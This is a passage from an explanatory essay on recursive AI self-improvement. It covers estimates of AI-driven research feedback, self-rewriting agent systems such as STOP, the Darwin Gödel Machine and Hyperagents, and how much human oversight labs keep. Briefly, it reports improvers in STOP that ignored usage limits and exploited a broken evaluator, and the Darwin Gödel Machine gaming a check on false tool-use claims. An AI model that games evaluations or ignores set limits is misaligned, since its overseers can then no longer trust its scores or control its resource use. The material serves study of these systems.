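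The actual increase in productivity per point is the least certain part. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), while 15% per point would have required about a ninefold rise.

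Multiplying the three figures gives 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or just under 0.6. If we treat this product as k and it stays constant, feedback would eventually make each outside improvement worth about 2.4 times its direct effect, but the loop would still need outside inputs to maintain its pace.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses the amount of code Anthropic merges to estimate that coding agents have more than doubled its researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. A doubling over the same 16 points would put k at about 0.3. Researchers' time is also only one input to research, so doubling their output doesn't double total research effort.

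Other assumptions give a higher k. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is one of several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, the highest of which is tenfold per year. If the tenfold estimate were right and research inputs had still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7% per ECI point, below the 9% figure. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI's usefulness was rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would be about 19% per point, above even the original threshold.

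The conclusion that k is below 1 therefore depends on numbers that nobody outside the labs can currently estimate precisely. In a 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and a co-author describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Futurist and novelist Ramez Naam gives a lower estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), writing that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If sustaining itself means reaching k = 1, k is now between 0.1 and 0.2, about the same as for Yudkowsky's compiler. Naam assumes that improving AI brings diminishing returns, and that these would remain even if AI did all the research. He also gives more weight to real research than to benchmarks, citing OpenAI data in which the company's models reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 15 minutes.

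In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam applies the same reasoning to large numbers of agents working in parallel. He thinks they solve many problems faster but are much less able to solve harder ones. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude, from an economic model, that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam says he could be wrong, and the data he relies on are changing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, twice the rate in March.

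A more recent METR study looks at results instead of adding up the steps in the loop. As quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, it found that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup.

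These figures allow a rough estimate of k. When the rate of progress is steady, k equals the share of progress that comes from feedback. If the earlier rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the 2, so k is about 0.4. The ends of METR's range give about 0.2 and 0.5. The true value would be higher if AI was already contributing in the earlier period, or if its recent contributions haven't yet had their full effect. Critics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* object that Anthropic redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

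Even a clear acceleration could have another cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such a new method can speed up progress for a while even if k stays the same.

All these estimates also depend on what counts as part of the loop. Burtsev shows that two labs can each have a k below 1 while their combined k is above 1. If each unit of improvement at either lab leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other, it leads to 1.1 units in total. The same applies to people and programs within one lab. Burtsev counts human researchers as part of the system, and Cunningham and colleagues hold human labour fixed rather than removing it. A lab could therefore pass either threshold even if its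 AI would level off without the researchers.

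## Programs that rewrite their own code around a language model

EURISKO could make useful changes to its heuristics only after Lenat divided them into short pieces. Language models have learned from enormous amounts of existing code, so they can write working changes dozens of lines long. Since 2023, researchers have built programs that use this ability to rewrite the code around the model, including the code that does the rewriting.

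### Longer edits that still work

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built from coding agents, programs that use a language model to find and fix faults in software. An agent's own code is also software, so the agent can work on it in the same way.

One of its edits dealt with fixes that were empty or changed only test files. The edit added a function to recognise such fixes, a loop that allowed up to three attempts, a step that restored the original files before each new attempt, and a note to the model about what had gone wrong. It also added tests for the new function and a setting for the number of attempts, which required matching changes in several parts of the program. Random changes would almost never produce all of these together.

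In the earlier example with invented numbers, a 60-line block of code survived an edit about 0.2% of the time. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 51.3% of the agents its program generated could still edit code. Many of these agents were no better than their parents, so 51.3% is a survival rate, and the hit rate was lower. Survival still matters, because a program that broke itself in 998 of every 1,000 edits could rarely test whether an edit had helped.

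The representation still matters. These programs use Python, which people designed and which is common in language models' training data, so what a model learned in training applies directly. People have therefore supplied both the representation and most of the knowledge of how to edit it. EURISKO's private vocabulary of slots would probably have suited a language model less well.

### STOP: an improver that improves itself

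In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program they called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a scoring function, prompts a language model for several better versions of the code, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also code, they could run it on itself.

This requires a score for improvers. If u is the scoring function for a task, s a starting solution and L the language model, an improver I produces the new solution I(u, s, L). The improver's own score, û, is the average score of the solutions it produces:

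û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over the sample tasks

Each round then uses the current improver to produce the next one:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

In the main experiment's sample task, the solution has to work out a hidden rule from labelled strings of ten bits and predict the labels of new strings. Under the rule, a string's label is 1 if an odd number of the bits at certain positions, such as the second and fifth, are 1s. Some of the given labels are wrong.

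With GPT-4 as the language model, average accuracy on new examples rose over one to three rounds. One improver from the fourth round, used without further changes, also beat the original on five other tasks. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, its solutions scored 75.1%, while the original improver's scored 21.2%. The smallest gain was on an assignment problem, where the score rose from 20.6% to 22.1%.

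GPT-4 proposed several standard search methods, including genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine candidates. Some versions changed characters at random, which was very unlikely to work. Lenat's early attempts to edit heuristics had a similar problem. Better versions had the language model write the mutations. GPT-4 also suggested splitting a program into functions and improving them one at a time, which resembles Lenat's solution of dividing heuristics into slots.

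With weaker models, the average score fell as the program kept rewriting itself. Only 12% of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs improved the score by at least 3%. The decline was more gradual with Mixtral, an open model, because most of its changes were trivial. GPT-3.5 had started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65% to 61%, so the starting score was a poor guide to which model could keep improving the program. GPT-3.5's ideas were generally reasonable, but it often implemented them too simply or incorrectly.

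Such a loop can stop improving completely. When most of the proposed changes did harm, GPT-3.5 sometimes produced an improver that accidentally returned whatever code it received. STOP selected this improver because it scored better than the harmful ones. Running such an improver on itself gives the same improver in every later round. STOP kept only one improver at a time, so it had no earlier version to return to.

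The evaluator also had flaws. In an early version, one solution returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape and got an accuracy of over 1,000%. This can happen if the scoring code compares every prediction with every answer. With 100 of each, about 5,000 of the 10,000 comparisons would match by chance, and dividing by the 100 predictions gives 5,000%. When nothing enforced the limits on language model use, improvers that ignored them scored better, so the loop favoured those improvers.

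### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents instead of a single current version. It began with one simple agent, which could run commands and use an editing tool that displayed or overwrote whole files. Each of its 80 iterations produced one new agent:

1. The program chooses a parent from the archive.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It then proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
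3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks and, if it still works, on 50 more. In the main experiment, the most promising agents faced another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent is partly random. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

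w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is proportional to w. An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With nine children, its weight drops to 0.05, about the same as the 0.047 for a childless agent that scores 20%. The rule therefore favours strong agents but keeps returning to weaker ones that the program has hardly tried.

*Goedel Machines*, which describes the original Gödel machine, shows that its rewrites would be optimal within the limits of what it can prove. The Darwin version gives up that guarantee and relies on test results. These were the scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and on a 50-task sample from Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages:

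| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full program | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain almost a third smaller than on the 50 tasks. The program had picked the best of many agents on those tasks, so some of the winner's success there was probably luck.

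The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so if all 41 or so working agents were tested this way, testing made up around two-thirds of the total cost. More efficient testing could therefore help a system like this as much as better ideas would.

### What self-modification and the archive added

In the third row of the table, the original agent makes every change, so improvements in later agents don't improve the editing. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system, so most of the improvement didn't require a self-improving editor. Self-modification added the remaining 11 and 10 points, and gains tapered off early without it.

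The archive had an even larger effect. Without it, the program always built on its newest working agent, so one bad edit made every later step harder. A version that always chose the best agent avoided this problem but still scored more than ten points below the full program on SWE-bench. Performance dropped twice along the winning agent's line of descent, at iterations 4 and 56, and a program that always chose the best agent would probably have built on a different agent at those points.

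These comparisons are limited partly because every version ran for the same number of iterations rather than on the same budget. The version without self-modification and the version without an archive each cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full program. Three runs of the full program on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that its Polyglot result was repeatable. Repeating the SWE-bench run in the same way would have cost tens of thousands of dollars more.

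The program could not change much of the loop, including the weights of its language models, the benchmark, the archive and the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues wrote the instructions that o1 used to diagnose problems. Because o1 saw the benchmark's hidden tests, the researchers inspected the logs and edits by hand for solutions written to pass particular tests, and found none. However, the Darwin Gödel Machine did game a check in the separate experiment on false claims about tool use.

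The best agent descended from the one created at iteration 56, where the drop occurred, so it must have appeared in the last third of the run. The program had not clearly reached a plateau by iteration 80, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have helped. They expected the underlying model to limit the program eventually.

### What happened when the model changed

Zhang and colleagues put other language models into the original agents and the best evolved ones. This makes it possible to compare better code with a better model:

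| Benchmark and model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The first row for each benchmark shows the model used for the tests during evolution. On SWE-bench, replacing it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the evolved agent's score by 9.5 points without any further self-modification. The same replacement did not improve the original agent's score. Perhaps the original agent's crude editing tool limited both models, so the newer one performed better only with better code around it.

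The result on Polyglot was nearly the opposite. Putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the original agent raised the score from 14.2% to 35.6%, more than the whole evolutionary run had achieved with o3-mini. The evolved code then added just over one percentage point. Most of the benefit on Polyglot seems to have been specific to o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models.

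A new model can therefore raise a score even when more rewriting might not, but how much it helps depends on the code around the model. The improvements carried over between benchmarks to some extent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, while the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original.

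The coding agent evolved by the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 50.0% on 200 SWE-bench tasks, about the same as the 51.0% scored by OpenHands, an open-source agent that skilled people designed and ran with the same Claude 3.5 model. The similar scores are consistent with the idea that the model limited how well either agent could do, but they could also be a coincidence.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

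An agent's own score may be a poor guide to whether it is worth modifying. Suppose agent A solves 45% of its tasks but its descendants average 38%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 48%. B looks like the better starting point even though A is the better coder. The Darwin Gödel Machine's weights depend on an agent's score and how many children it has, but not on how well those children do.

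The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), from a group at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, changes this rule. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), it chooses which agent to modify based on the performance of a parent and all its descendants. This measure is called "clade-level metaproductivity", after the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Lenat faced a similar problem when testing EURISKO's heuristics.

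The measure needs descendants, which take time and money to produce. At $350 per test, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, testing five descendants from each of ten candidates would cost $17,500. A new agent, however promising, also has no descendants to measure. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the measure's true value would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the program has only an estimate from the descendants it has tested so far.

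*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%). The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 50.0%. The difference is weak evidence that the new selection rule is better, because the two systems used different language models and the standard error with only 60 tasks is about six percentage points.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* also lists a result much higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0%. In 2026, Liu and colleagues reported scores of 78.3% on the 60 tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot, using the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But a final score with a new model doesn't show how much any self-modification contributed. Measuring that contribution requires testing the unmodified agent with the same model, as Zhang and colleagues did.

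It is also unclear how much an archive helps in general. SICA, a self-improving coding agent from 2025, has its best agent write the next changes, and its reported score rose from 17% to 53% on a random selection of SWE-bench tasks. When Zhang and colleagues imitated this approach, their version reached only 39.7%. The starting agent, tools and tasks differed, and any of these could explain the gap.

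Other designs change different parts of the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-agent, which modifies its tools while it works on a software problem instead of needing a long evolutionary run first. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a coding agent alongside a reviewer that comments on each Polyglot task before the full evaluation. Part of the judging can therefore improve with the agent, but the final evaluation still depends on the benchmark.

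### Letting the improvement procedure change

The Darwin Gödel Machine could get better at changing its own code by getting better at coding. This advantage disappears in other subjects, since getting better at judging research papers, for example, doesn't make a program better at changing its own code. The fixed instructions for o1 were also about coding, so people had to rewrite them for each new subject.

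In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a program change its own procedure for making improvements. A hyperagent has one part that performs the task and another, the meta agent, that modifies the whole program, including itself. The initial meta agent had almost no guidance. Its instruction was to modify any part of the codebase, and it also received the earlier test results and the number of iterations left.

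On Polyglot, 80 iterations raised the score on the 50-task sample from 14.0% to 34.0%, the median of five runs. This was close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 38.0%, without instructions written specially for coding. Zhang and colleagues then ran the program for 100 iterations on two other subjects at once. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a paper. The other was to write reward functions, which tell a learning program what to aim for, for training a simulated four-legged robot. The median scores on new tasks were:

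| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent can't change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions rewritten by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The last row shows how much the older program depended on people when it moved beyond coding. Hyperagents did slightly better without that help, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that Hyperagents replaced one human contribution, the instructions for improving the program in each new subject.

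The initial score of 0.0 exaggerates the improvement in paper review. The initial agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, although its language model may have been able to judge papers. If half the papers had been accepted, random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5. Learning the format improved the program, but the rise from about 0.5 to 0.710 is better evidence of its judgment.

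The meta agent did learn things that helped in a new subject. The researchers gave hyperagents from the earlier runs the task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and kept the meta agent fixed for 50 iterations to measure how well it could improve the part that did the grading. The initial meta agent achieved a median improvement of 0.0, while those from earlier runs achieved 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the part that performed the task gave 0.100. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from a better procedure for making improvements.

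The meta agents had added some ordinary record-keeping. One hyperagent wrote a tracker that compared average scores in recent and earlier generations. Another addition was a memory that stored explanations as well as scores. One entry recorded that generation 55 had judged papers with 63% accuracy but rejected too many, while generation 64 had 61% accuracy and a better balance. After a later change overcorrected, the agent accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, so the next edit set stricter conditions for acceptance. EURISKO had similarly turned its mistake with H12 into rules about which edits to avoid.

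### Where the longer runs levelled off

Zhang and colleagues also ran hyperagents on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, with the meta agent free to change. Hyperagents from the earlier runs reached a median score of 0.640, and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Experience from other subjects had given the program a large lead after 50 iterations, but there was little sign that it raised the final score.

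The transferred hyperagents had already reached a median of 0.630 in the 50-iteration test, even with their meta agents fixed. With four times as many iterations and meta agents that could be improved further, the median was only 0.010 higher. These were separate experiments with wide confidence intervals, so the results aren't points on a single curve. But together they suggest a plateau somewhere above 0.6, and the pattern looks more like Yudkowsky's compiler than like a loop whose gains keep growing.

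On this task, the program improved a good human-designed grader and scored higher that way than when it began with a simple agent. The grader, ProofAutoGrader, scored 0.670 on the same test. The researchers combined it with a meta agent from an earlier run, and 200 iterations raised the score to 0.700. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601.

Zhang and colleagues note that gains become harder as scores rise, and they don't claim to have shown self-accelerating or unlimited improvement. They identify the fixed set of tasks and the fixed outer loop as constraints. The frozen language model could also have limited improvement, if it couldn't follow the harder proofs well enough to grade them. Repeating the 200 iterations with a stronger model but the same tasks would help distinguish between these explanations.

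Hyperagents could change their prompts, tools, memory and use of the language model, but not the evaluator, the task data, the model's weights or the number of iterations. Zhang and colleagues fixed these to stop the program from gaming the evaluation and to make runs comparable, much as Lenat protected part of EURISKO's code. The rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed in the main experiments. The researchers let the program change that rule in preliminary tests, but whether it can reliably find a better one than people have designed is still an open question.

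### AlphaEvolve: searching against a human-written evaluator

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a similar evolutionary search but normally applies it to a user's program rather than its own. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps. A person writes an initial program, instructions for the task and an evaluator that scores the results. AlphaEvolve selects programs from its database and asks language models to modify them. It then compiles and scores the new versions and adds only the best correct ones to the database.

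AlphaEvolve is also designed to keep its programs varied. It evolves several separate populations, so that a single early success doesn't take over all of them. It also keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, these methods preserve programs that may prove useful only after several more changes.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies this search to mathematical problems, where each program in the population encodes a possible solution. The language model varies the programs, and an evaluator, typically provided by the user, scores them to determine which ones are kept. The score can plateau because the search has succeeded. If the task is to arrange objects in the smallest possible space, the score can't improve after a program finds the best arrangement, even with more iterations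 or a stronger model. For the system to make further progress, someone has to supply a different problem.

Writing the evaluator can take a lot of work, even though it is a small part of the loop. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months refining their goals as AlphaEvolve's results came in. They discovered constraints they hadn't stated and looked for scoring methods that led the search to valid solutions. In these projects, people learned how the evaluator should score solutions by watching the search go wrong. Once the evaluator is right, a search may run without human correction.

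AlphaEvolve can also help develop its own underlying models. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster code for matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. Training a language model consists largely of matrix multiplication, so faster code for it can make the next model cheaper to train, and AlphaEvolve may then write better code with that model.

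One such improvement may still have only a small effect. If a piece of code takes up 5% of training time, making it 20% faster cuts the total by only about 0.8%. To keep speeding up training, AlphaEvolve would need to find improvements in many parts of the process, and people would still have to write evaluators for them and train the new model.

In *CodeEvolve* (2025), other researchers used an open system to match or exceed AlphaEvolve's reported scores on five of nine benchmarks. The system also performed well with open-weight models, which anyone can download. This suggests that Google's own models aren't essential for at least some of these discoveries. For all nine benchmarks, however, people had already turned the problem into something a computer could score.

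## How much human direction AI research systems still receive

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents could rewrite the code around a language model but not the model itself. The companies that train language models can change both, and they now use their current models to help build the next ones. Their research is therefore the closest thing so far to a loop in which an AI system improves its own successor. People still do some of the work, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much.

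### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", which the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) defines as completing most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision.

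In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so close human direction was still the most common arrangement. Anthropic found no work at AL5, which would require the system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

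The word "leads" can suggest more independence than the definition requires. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run is slow, and Claude diagnoses the fault, fixes it and tests the fix, Claude counts as having led the task. But the researcher noticed the problem, thought it worth solving and supervised the work. The index measures how much of a task people hand over, and gives much less information about who decides which tasks are worth doing.

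Claude also did the rating, based on Anthropic's internal work records, including Slack messages. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that researchers sampled 20% of the work each week in July and that a Claude-based agent classified 15,000 tasks. The work records may leave out a conversation in which someone spotted a mistake or suggested the approach that worked, and an agent that reads only the records would then give Claude too much credit. Having people rate a random sample of the same tasks would help show how large this error is.

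The share of tasks led by AI could also be overstated if people move on to new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. Suppose a list has 100 tasks of equal size and AI leads 26 of them. If people have taken on 30 tasks that aren't on the list, the true share is 26 out of 130, or 20%. Anthropic checked for this by comparing the work with a set of tasks from January 2026 and, according to TecnoAndroid, found no increase in entirely new tasks done by people.

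Even an accurate estimate of AI's share of the work doesn't measure its share of the progress, because one good choice of experiment can matter more than a hundred routine repairs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking several measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of labour. This measure is imperfect, since companies may buy more computers for reasons other than automation, but it doesn't depend on a model's assessment of its own work.

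### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

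Before June 2026, agents across OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Running time is a poor measure of independence, though, because an agent can spend eight hours on an experiment that a person chose in five minutes.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. In January, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were doing more of every type of work, and technical help and experiment monitoring had grown notably, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. Counting output this way understates planning, since the decision to abandon a project may take one sentence. Still, the small fraction is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people set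 the priorities.

Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI found that more than half of those agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. This is the figure closest to a measure of human correction. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

Like Lenat's morning reviews, these interventions may or may not have been necessary. A person might correct a misunderstanding that would have made the agent fail, or just save it an hour by pointing to the right file. To find out, OpenAI could let agents continue without help on a random half of such tasks. If they succeeded 60% of the time with help and 55% without, people would mostly be saving time. If the rate without help were 20%, most of the successes would depend on human help. OpenAI's report includes no such comparison.

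Some human help has become less necessary. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. OpenAI's staff say agents are especially good at this kind of troubleshooting, where the researcher already knows what the experiment should do.

### Agents with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when agents get a research question and very little further guidance. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training.

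One question asked how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. The researchers worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers. People therefore chose the problems and judged the results, but left nearly everything in between to the agents.

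Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to the web and to processors for experiments. It could delegate work to other agents and request reviews of its drafts from AI tools. Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times. In these interventions, they repaired a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the original five-day deadline by 24 hours, and asked for clearer writing, but did not tell the agents what to investigate.

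The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rated one paper 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

Both authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents gave up on these ideas too easily, after testing them on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed tests.

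Reviews were not enough to make the work succeed. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. They rarely used the option of starting again with a fresh agent that had no information about the failed approach, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

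This failure differs from H59's. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to game the evaluation, and the agents honestly reported negative results. Their evaluator gave roughly the right verdict, but the agents didn't use it to choose a better direction. The evaluator's quality is less clear, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

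The researchers also tried letting a model improve the program around the agents. They gave Claude Fable 5 the records of two earlier pilot runs and asked it to prevent the failures in those runs from recurring. The model relied too heavily on single examples and replaced rules and heuristics throughout the program, but none of its changes seemed to address the main problems. This was a single attempt, and Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Still, the result resembles EURISKO's difficulty, because the model could easily produce new heuristics but didn't find the ones needed to improve the search.

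The results cover only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, over a much longer period and with far more computing. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw many of the same failures. That agent managed its money differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

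### Questions with a built-in test

Agents have done much better when people have already turned the question into a target. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers mitigated all ten target failures. A target failure identifies what is wrong before the research begins and suggests a natural way to test the result, by checking whether the failure still happens. Neither of Kirgis and colleagues' questions came with such a definite target or test.

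Kirgis and colleagues describe another success, a 2026 project in which Wen and colleagues used agents to look for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents' methods were scored by the trained model's performance, and Wen and colleagues reported that the agents did better than humans in a limited comparison. As with AlphaEvolve, the agents could search for days without correction because people had supplied a goal and an automatic evaluator.

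The contrast suggests that agents now need less help with carrying out research than with deciding what would count as an answer. But the projects differ in their models, budgets and subjects as well as in how open their questions were, so the contrast doesn't prove this. A better test would give the same agents one problem in two forms, first as an open question and then with a fixed score, and have the same experts judge both results.

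It is also unclear how much of this judgment a self-improving loop needs. If most progress at AI companies comes from raising scores on known metrics, agents that can't write a good conference paper might still improve their successors. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

### Faster research with people still in the loop

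Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that was attributable to AI. About six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. The two findings are compatible because METR's estimate covers acceleration from every cause.

If AI caused 80% of the doubling, as METR guessed, AI alone would have raised the rate from 1 to 1.8. But METR also considered a tripling plausible, and with the same 80% share, AI alone would then have raised the rate to 2.6.

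thezvi reports that the system card itself had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Whether Anthropic has passed such a threshold therefore depends on uncertain estimates of both the total speedup and AI's share of it.

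METR had unusually good access for an outside group, including scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and about fifteen interviews. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup. It found staff members' own estimates of AI's benefit harder to interpret.

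Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, and a smaller part from fully autonomous work. A tool that makes every researcher twice as productive could double the rate of progress without being able to do any research alone. The acceleration is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if people stopped taking part in the research, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more.

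METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public report, so outside readers can't check it.

thezvi also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's index and expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures rises about four percentage points a month. It would pass 50% in early 2027 and reach 100% in early 2028. But even at 100%, people would still be writing the high-level prompts and supervising the work. Moving from AL4 to AL5 requires the system to find its own problems, and a rising share of AL4 work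 doesn't measure progress towards that.

People can also become the slowest part of the process. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By then, human code review had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Writing code faster doesn't shorten the review, so each further speedup saves less time, as in Cunningham and colleagues' example of a two-step process.

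### Oversight kept for safety

Code review might slow the loop because the AI's code contains so many mistakes that the next model would be worse without review. In that case, the loop needs human direction to make progress. Or the code may nearly always be good, and the company may keep the review in case of a rare but dangerous change. Then people have chosen to keep control, and the review shows little about what the system could do alone.

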